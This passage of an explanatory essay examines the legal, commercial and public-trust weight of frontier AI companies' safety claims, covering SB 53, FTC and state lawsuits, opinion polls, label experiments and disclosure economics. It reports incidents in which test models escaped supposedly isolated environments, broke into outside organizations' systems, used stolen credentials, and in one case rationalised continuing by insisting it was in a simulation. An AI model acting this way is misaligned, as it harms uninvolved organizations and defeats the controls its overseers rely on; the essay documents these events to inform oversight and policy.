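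The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident." Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once the catastrophe has happened. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if there is evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk and the behavior occurs outside tests designed to bring it out. An attack that harms a company's computers but injures nobody can easily fall outside all four categories. The Assembly committee noted that legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

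The EU's code is broader on this point. It requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The chief executive of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI had declined to support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, and it made its request with only days left in the legislative session. It was unclear whether the request would succeed.

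### Safety claims as statements to consumers

A safety claim that falls outside SB 53 can still break older laws against misleading the public. These laws don't mention AI, and they apply to blog posts and interviews as well as system cards.

Under its long-standing policy, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably under the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a company that advertises a 99% refusal rate should already have sound tests to support that figure.

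The FTC's deception doctrine fits some safety claims better than others. An investigator could check a factual claim like "Our filters cover every user," but "Our models are built responsibly" is closer to puffery, a boast so general that a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on it. It can also be difficult to show that a claim is material, meaning likely to affect a buyer's decision. Whether a company tests dangerous models in isolation might matter to a hospital choosing an AI supplier but may not matter to someone using a chatbot to plan dinner.

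In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless a specific rule covers it. It would more often seek an order, then penalize the company if it broke that order. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that these investigations grew just as companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework set out by President Trump.

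### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further, in two groups of cases. The first concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the suit alleges that the company used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded warnings about potential harms. Eight more states sued on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

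On August 4, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, sent on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they criticized OpenAI for not making sure that its supposedly isolated test environment was cut off from the internet. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

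California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. Bonta sued under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

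Hugging Face and the other organizations whose systems OpenAI's models entered were not relying on OpenAI's claims when they were attacked, so a case based only on deception would miss much of the harm. Nuisance law lets the state argue that unsafe testing endangers the public whatever the company said about it. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, which is less than under SB 53, but the total can grow quickly if a court finds many violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from those practices and return money it obtained improperly.

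OpenAI has acknowledged some of the underlying facts. In an August report, it said its experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The complaint's allegations about what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether its assurances were misleading are disputed, and the state still has to prove them.

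According to Xinhua, Bonta says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If the count is right, the public learned of at most about a third of the incidents through voluntary disclosure. That gap wouldn't by itself prove deception, because a company may have no duty to publish every incident. It would be stronger evidence of deception if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full account, or if the undisclosed incidents contradicted what it had said about its controls.

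Even these numbers come from OpenAI. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. A regulator that can demand records may still spend months arguing over access before it can check a company's claims.

### Safety claims as statements to investors

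Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks, and in these disclosures they have a reason to sound worried. In its registration statement, the S-1 form that a US company files before a stock market listing, Anthropic warns about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident." According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover that harm. Anthropic also said in the same November amendment that it had reached its safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

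This warning and a risk report that calls catastrophe unlikely can both be true, because the report gives the probability of the event and the warning tells investors how bad it would be. A 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss is low, but the expected loss is still $1 billion. Readers of a system card who see only the word "low" might not realize how much potential damage the company has in mind.

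Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the company's S-1 contains a false statement of material fact or is misleading because it omits a material fact. The company can be liable even if it acted honestly, whereas SB 53 has a good-faith exception.

Many safety claims, however, are opinions, such as OpenAI's belief that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached it. A company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could be liable if it had never tested them, or if its own experts had said they were inadequate.

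Nobody can prove in advance that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but a court can ask what evidence supported a company's safety claim and whether the company hid contrary evidence.

### Does liability make companies vaguer?

Critics of legal liability worry that it will punish candor. If companies can be sued over precise promises but not vague ones, their lawyers will remove the precise ones. The public might then know less than it did when the documents were voluntary.

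Laws that hold companies to their own safety claims can encourage them to keep those claims vague. Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a weak one. Companies also face less risk under consumer law for general boasts than for specific claims. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's ambiguous wording gave the company an argument that a clearer rule would not have allowed.

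Honest warnings can also become evidence against the company that makes them. In November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from their models. The nonprofits quote the warning in Anthropic's S-1 and statements by several of the companies' leaders that AI could cause catastrophe. The suit may not succeed, because private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law usually have to show that the conduct caused them to lose money or property, which is harder for an advocacy group than for an injured customer. Even so, the complaint might lead a cautious lawyer to advise an executive to say less about risk in public.

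However, companies were making their promises less exact before these laws applied to them. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer in October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. It loosened more of its commitments in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, but cited competition from other developers as the reason. Liability may have contributed, but the timing doesn't show that it was the main cause.

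Supporters of these laws reply that a company can't avoid the ban on misleading statements by publishing nothing, as it could if the law only punished false claims. A large developer in California has to publish a framework and, for each new model it deploys, summarize its risk assessments and their results.

This reply is weaker when companies publish vague claims than when they publish nothing. SB 53 requires "summaries" without saying how detailed they must be. A company could report that it tested a model for biological risk and found the risk acceptable, but leave out the scores, the number of attempts and the reasons for its cut-offs. Outsiders would then have little to check. The EU's code does more to prevent this because it calls for measurable risk levels and a detailed report to the AI Office, although the public may never read that report.

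Vague claims also carry some legal risk. Omissions can make a statement misleading under consumer and securities law, and a company that writes "our safeguards are effective" while knowing of a serious gap isn't protected just because it avoided numbers. Under SB 53's good-faith exception, a company that publishes its reasons and doubts will also find it easier to show that its conclusion was reasonable.

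The critics are right mainly about promises, because a legal duty to follow self-written rules gives companies a reason to write looser ones. Their case is weaker for factual reports, where a legislature can require companies to include the number of trials, known gaps in the safeguards, disagreements among reviewers, and incidents that harmed outsiders even if nobody was injured. A company could still interpret its results generously, but it would have to publish enough for readers to challenge that interpretation.

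## How safety claims affect public trust

Most people affected by a safety claim will never check it. They can only decide how much to trust the company, and they can trust it too much or too little.

Trust is something people give, while trustworthiness is a quality of the company or system they trust. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues adopt a common definition of trust: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Ability, goodwill and integrity can all help justify this willingness. An AI company can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, it may report its failures honestly but be bad at preventing them.

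People who trust a system more than it deserves may rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little may reject something useful. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, call these errors overtrust and undertrust. A hospital overtrusts if it reads "low risk" in a system card and skips its own tests. A voter undertrusts if she dismisses a well-supported warning because it came from a company. The aim is "calibrated" trust, which rises and falls with the evidence, because raising trust in every safety claim would also raise trust in the bad ones.

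The same problem arises when an auditor vouches for a claim. Suppose half of all AI systems deserve trust, and the auditor passes 95% of those. If it also passes 10% of the other half, a system that passes has a 90% chance of deserving trust. If it passes 60% of the other half, the chance is only 61%, but the public sees the same certificate.

### From the system card to the public

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans' main sources of information about AI include social media, traditional news and science communicators. A safety claim can lose its qualifications before it reaches any of them. OpenAI's short overview of Astra, for example, lacks a warning that appears in the full card.

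Journalists sometimes report doubts that published safety claims leave out. Huo (2026) told public radio audiences in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were working more with outside evaluators, but that people question the evaluators' science and independence.

News reports can also introduce mistakes, including about public trust. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% in 2023. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* gave 31% as the 2023 figure, so the share appeared to have risen steadily since 2023, when it had actually fallen and then risen again.

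The public also tends to learn of outside reviewers' verdicts secondhand, because few people read the long documents behind them. The blogger thezvi read 186 pages to write his commentary on Anthropic's August risk report.

Safety claims also affect trust through the businesses that buy AI products. A bank that builds a customer service tool on a frontier model may ask the developer for test results or certificates before it buys. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats audits and certificates as signals for customers, investors and regulators, who know less about a product than its developer does. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that procurement leaders need such signals to tell which companies can substantiate their claims.

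The bank's customers may hear nothing about these checks. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reviewed what 1,002 of the largest US-based companies had disclosed about AI by August 2026. Nearly half had disclosed nothing on any of nine issues, and only 10% had published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Some of the companies that disclosed nothing may still question their AI suppliers closely, but their customers cannot tell which ones do.

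### What Americans say about AI companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

In a February 2026 Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, more than the 59% who doubted that companies would develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the parties' earlier positions (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

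Self-regulation is unpopular. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 16% said AI companies should generally have the final say when they disagree with the government about safety, while 49% chose the government and 35% weren't sure. Daily AI users are more open to industry oversight. Just Capital found that 29% of them wanted an industry coalition to monitor safety, compared with 18% of all adults.

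Independent testing has much broader support. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. In 2025, Gallup also found majority support for independent expert testing. These polls don't establish who counts as independent, though, and Just Capital found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety.

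| Poll of US adults | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
| Gallup | 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026; 1,690 people | Require companies to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support, 11% oppose |
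| Verasight | Same poll | Require independent review of those systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% "a lot" or "some"; 74% "not so much" or none |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. The exact percentages depend on the wording, since many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

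No question in the table measures whether people believe a particular safety claim. Verasight came closer by asking whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

People can also use AI without trusting the companies that make it, so high usage is poor evidence that the public believes those companies' assurances. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), more Americans use AI every week than view it favorably.

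These results may not apply elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that majorities in most of the countries surveyed think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Southeast Asians were the most optimistic and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI.

### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

In July and August 2026, the public learned that AI models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and that Anthropic's biological filters had been off for months for its contractors. Polls taken before and after give conflicting evidence on whether the news made people more negative about AI.

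Quinnipiac's polls suggest that safety claims had little effect on public opinion between March and September. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to four points, so opinion may not have changed.

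Other September polls were more negative. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September 18–21 survey, found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But Navigator Research found that opinion improved from 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable in September to 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable by October 1–5.

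Some of the decline in trust probably came before the incidents. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Gallup published the results by late July, so it had probably finished most of its interviews before people heard much about the break-ins. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and August 2026, but that period is too long to connect the rise to one summer.

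Even a sharp drop in public trust in August would not show that safety claims had caused it, because people were also hearing about layoffs, new models and an election campaign. Those who reacted to the break-ins might have been frightened by the attacks themselves, whatever the companies had promised. To separate the effect of an incident from the effect of earlier assurances, researchers could run an experiment in which they tell everyone about the incident but tell only a randomly chosen half about the company's assurances.

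### Experiments with labels and certificates

Researchers don't appear to have run any experiment that directly tests how the public reacts to safety claims about frontier models. The closest evidence comes from studies of certification labels on simpler, mostly hypothetical AI products.

de Almeida and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job through an AI system called MyJob. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated the system's competence (cognitive trust) and its goodwill and integrity (affective trust). Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, instead used a traffic-light label with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, tested several kinds of trust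 seal.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues, study 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Hiring system with or without a label | Up 0.84 points (affective) and 0.95 (cognitive) on a 7-point scale |
| de Almeida and colleagues, study 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | No label, a simple label, or one listing seven requirements | Simple: up 1.53 and 2.06. Detailed: up 1.97 and 2.63 |
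| de Almeida and colleagues, study 3 | 846, nearly all in the UK | Label or no label, for high-stakes and low-stakes systems | Affective trust up about 1 point, with no clear difference by stakes |
| Pfeuffer | 100 in Germany and Austria | Red, yellow, green or no label on smart fridges and voice assistants | Rose with each level of the label |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 online | Automated investment adviser with no information, a certificate or a mathematical proof | Almost none |
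| Wischnewski and colleagues | Users of an AI system | Different trust seals | Generally none, but higher among people who trusted the issuer |

The effects in de Almeida's studies are large, at one or two points on a seven-point scale, which can turn mild distrust into mild trust. But participants knew almost nothing else about the system, and the researchers had explained what the label meant. Someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT already has opinions about it, so a label would probably matter less. The first two studies also recruited people through social media and personal messages, so their results generalize less reliably to the public than those of the third.

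In an investment study, Tausch and colleagues told some participants that the adviser had a certificate from a reliable agency, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither statement changed participants' trust much, but learning afterward whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed it substantially. The median investment was 30% higher with the verified adviser, but this difference was only descriptive. If people judge frontier models in the same way, incidents will affect their trust more than system cards will.

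The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues about the issuer may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in the third de Almeida study read that a specialized foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system, which makes the issuer sound independent and competent. A company's own claim about its model would probably have less effect, because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies.

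These experiments measure whether people trust labeled systems more, not whether those systems are trustworthy. Pfeuffer randomly assigned traffic-light labels to invented products, with no criteria behind the levels, and participants still followed them. If people can't check the underlying evidence, an easily understood label could as easily lead them to trust a system too much as to trust it the right amount.

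Certification can also backfire. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarized an experiment in which unreliable systems disappointed people more when the systems were certified, because certification had raised people's expectations. This account is secondhand, but the effect is plausible, and it would matter to a company that had publicly praised safeguards that later failed.

### Does candor cost trust?

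Anthropic risked its reputation in August 2026 by disclosing the gap in its filters and raising some of its risk ratings in its risk report.

thezvi, who had at first been skeptical of these reports, called this one a "moderately positive update overall." He had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad, but not to volunteer all of them. He added that his view assumed Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

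thezvi was much less impressed by Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic reasoned that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. He replied that the company had overlooked 141,006 cases of unintended internet access during testing until events at OpenAI prompted a review. He didn't accept that ruling out eight specific routes to disaster was enough to rule out the rest. He also complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

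The report raised his opinion of Anthropic's honesty but did not persuade him that the company had its risks under control. This is roughly how a reader with calibrated trust should respond to an admission of failure, which can be a reason to think better of a company's integrity and worse of its ability.

But thezvi is an unusually patient reader. Someone who saw only the headlines would have learned from The Next Web that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its "bioweapon filters off," and from Axios that Anthropic saw AI risks rising. Neither headline credits the company for disclosing the problem. No poll has isolated the report's effect on the wider public.

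The label experiments suggest why companies might hesitate to be this open. Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabeled products about the same as products with a yellow label. If people judge AI companies similarly, a company that publishes bad news may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's problems are more serious. In the third de Almeida study, however, people who had seen a labeled system had less confidence in the competence of an unlabeled one. Withholding information may therefore hurt a company more once people expect disclosure. If every developer had to report its failures, candid developers would not be compared with silent rivals.

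### The charge of commercial motive

Some critics think that companies' safety statements serve their profits, whether the statements reassure people or alarm them. Reassurance helps sell a product, and critics call it "safety-washing" when a company exaggerates its precautions. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the public is increasingly skeptical about safety-washing.

Companies can also benefit commercially from warning about their own models. A company that calls its model dangerous signals to customers that the model is powerful, and it may persuade legislators to pass rules that its competitors find harder to meet. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Because people can download and run the Chinese models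 themselves, restrictions on releasing such models could push customers back toward the American companies' paid services.

In a Verasight survey, 43% of Americans said the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed primarily to benefit the companies. Another 9% said they were primarily meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure.

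Anthropic responds with the same argument it makes against stopping alone, which is that careful developers need to stay at the frontier. On this view, commercial success pays for safety research and gives the company influence over how others behave. The companies can also point out that some of the rules they support, such as OpenAI's proposed extension of SB 53, would apply to them first, and that SB 53's most demanding requirements don't apply to small competitors.

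This answer is reasonable, but it makes the company's interests hard to tell apart from the public's, because almost anything that helps Anthropic compete could count as good for safety. The critics' theory has a similar weakness. It is hard to disprove because it explains reassurances and warnings equally well. A commercial motive also doesn't make a claim false, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

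A company's actions are better evidence of its motives when they go against its own interests, as OpenAI's delay of Astra did. In Just Capital's online poll of 1,000 adults on August 18, 2026, 55% said that slowing down AI development would increase their trust in the models, as did 72% of daily users. The poll didn't use a random sample, and people aren't always good at predicting their own reactions.

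Admissions of failure are also hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber ability could attract customers, but Anthropic's disclosure of the filter gap advertised nothing. The disclosure may still have served Anthropic's interests, since the news would probably have done more damage if a contractor had revealed it first.

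## What a claim is worth when outsiders cannot check it

Outsiders can't check most of a company's safety claims, so its motives matter more. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important claims are the hardest to check.

### The biggest claims are the hardest to rerun

They write that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a result has bigger consequences. They think the reverse is often true in frontier AI safety, and call this an "evidential inversion." They illustrate it by ranking five kinds of claim.

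| Claim | Consequence | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a standard image test | Low to moderate | Code, model weights and a fixed test set |
| Score on a general knowledge test | Moderate | Often the questions |
| Pass rate on a safety test | High | A summary statistic |
| Red-team finding about help with weapons | Very high | A description in prose, without the protocol |
| Conclusion about a model's risk to society | "Governance-defining" | Almost no method that they could trace |

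Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as their main example because they knew of no release with more cooperative disclosure. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute and a center at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment and relied largely on its own methods to test the model's abilities, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

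The ranking is the researchers' judgment, since they didn't measure how reproducible a sample of claims was. Part of the pattern also depends on what is being claimed. Rerunning Anthropic's automated CB-2 tests could expose mistakes or selective reporting, but it couldn't establish whether Mythos 5.1 can replace a weapons specialist.

### The transparency scores

Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that disclosure is getting worse, citing an annual index of AI developers' transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a 9-point drop in a weighted average of flagship developers, but the index's overall average fell by 17 points.

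That drop exaggerates the change in the companies' behavior. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, they now count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the project.

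The total score is a poor guide to safety claims because the index also covers topics such as training data, energy use and terms of service. The items on testing are more relevant. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the finding that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on "model information," but that category covers details such as a model's size and design, which an outsider may not need in order to check a refusal rate.

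| What the company tested | Companies that published results, out of 13 | Companies whose tests outsiders could rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | 12 | 2 |
| The model's risks | 4 | 1 |
| How well safeguards added in training work | 3 | 0 |

These numbers only partly support the argument. Companies publish much less about risks than about abilities, and Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good ability scores help sell a model, while bad risk results could invite lawsuits. But outsiders can hardly rerun the ability tests either, so part of the problem is that companies are secretive about their testing in general.

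None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has seen a question before may answer it from memory. A model trained on a safety test's prompts might refuse them but still answer similar ones.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM reported that one version of its Granite model cost $10 million in total, which is very little by frontier standards, so it probably risked less by being open. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models believed to have used the most. The scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect, so they may understate what the companies publish now.

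### Quality that buyers cannot see

The classic example of a market where sellers know more about quality than buyers do is the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they keep them, buyers realize that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though a sale at $9,000 would have made both buyer and seller better off.

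Safety monitoring on the scale of OpenAI's for Astra is expensive. If customers can't tell a company that pays for it from one that only claims to, they won't pay extra for it. The company that does the monitoring may stay in business, but it has a reason to cut safety work that outsiders can't see.

A used-car buyer finds out within a few months whether the car is any good, but buyers can't judge some qualities even after the purchase. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence" qualities. For example, a driver may never find out whether a repair was necessary. Protection against a rare catastrophe is also a credence quality. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance each year of causing a visible disaster, and a safe model has none. Someone who was 90% sure that a model was safe should be only 90.5% sure after a year without a disaster.

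Companies can tell people that their models are safe even when nobody outside can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that if a speaker can make a statement without effort or penalty and nobody can verify it, it can inform listeners only to the extent that their interests match the speaker's. Economists call this "cheap talk." An AI company and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so a safety claim carries some information. But they may disagree about how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk, so the claim is least informative when the release decision is close.

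A company can be sued or lose customers over a false safety claim, but the deterrent depends on how likely somebody is to find out. If there is a one in 20 chance that anyone discovers a false statement, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is an expected penalty of $50,000. The damage to the company's reputation could be much larger, but that also depends on somebody finding out.

Akerlof pointed out that markets develop remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. The transparency index shows hints of this, as its three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. Five of the biggest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

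### How much an unchecked claim should change a reader's mind

A small calculation can show how much a claim is worth. The numbers are invented.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe. A reader who knows only this should be 90% confident in any one of them. Companies call 99% of the safe models safe, which makes 891 claims. They also call 80% of the unsafe models safe, which makes another 80. The probability that a model with a claim really is safe is therefore

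891 / (891 + 80) ≈ 92%.

The claim has raised the reader's confidence by only two percentage points, because the company would probably have made it either way.

Now suppose an outside check stops most of the false claims, so that only 20% of the unsafe models get one. If the check doesn't hold up any safe models, the probability becomes

891 / (891 + 20) ≈ 98%.

The share of models with a claim that are actually unsafe has fallen from about 8% to 2%.

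A check is worth more to a reader who starts out skeptical.

| Reader's confidence that the model is safe | Before the claim | After an unchecked claim | After a checked claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic reader | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Skeptical reader | 50% | 55% | 83% |

An unchecked claim narrows the gap between the two readers from 40 points to 37, while a checked claim narrows it to 15. The small effect of unchecked claims may be one reason why arguments about AI safety rarely end when a company publishes another system card.

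A missing claim can be more informative than a published one. In the unchecked case, companies publish no claim for 9 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones, so the sympathetic reader's confidence that a model without a claim is safe should fall to 31%.

The result depends mostly on how often unsafe models get a "safe" claim. The 80% in the example includes honest mistakes as well as lies, because an honest company will call an unsafe model safe if its tests miss the danger.

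### When the company doesn't know either

Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's account, who know whether they are selling a lemon, an AI company may not know whether its own model is defective, or even whether its own tests are. Anthropic learned this in the summer of 2026, when it found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. An outside company called Irregular had built the environment, and according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew it was online.

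| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of customer or business records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
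| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic started looking for break-ins by Claude only because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack on July 21, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found the first three incidents, which involved six runs. Someone reading 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves.

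The first search was also incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic discovered this set in August while collecting files for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports that the larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

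That is much better evidence than the first search, although it still depends on Claude's ability to recognize a serious case. As with the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, Anthropic had been relying on a control that wasn't in place. Both discoveries also followed outside prompting. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR, before METR had examined anything.

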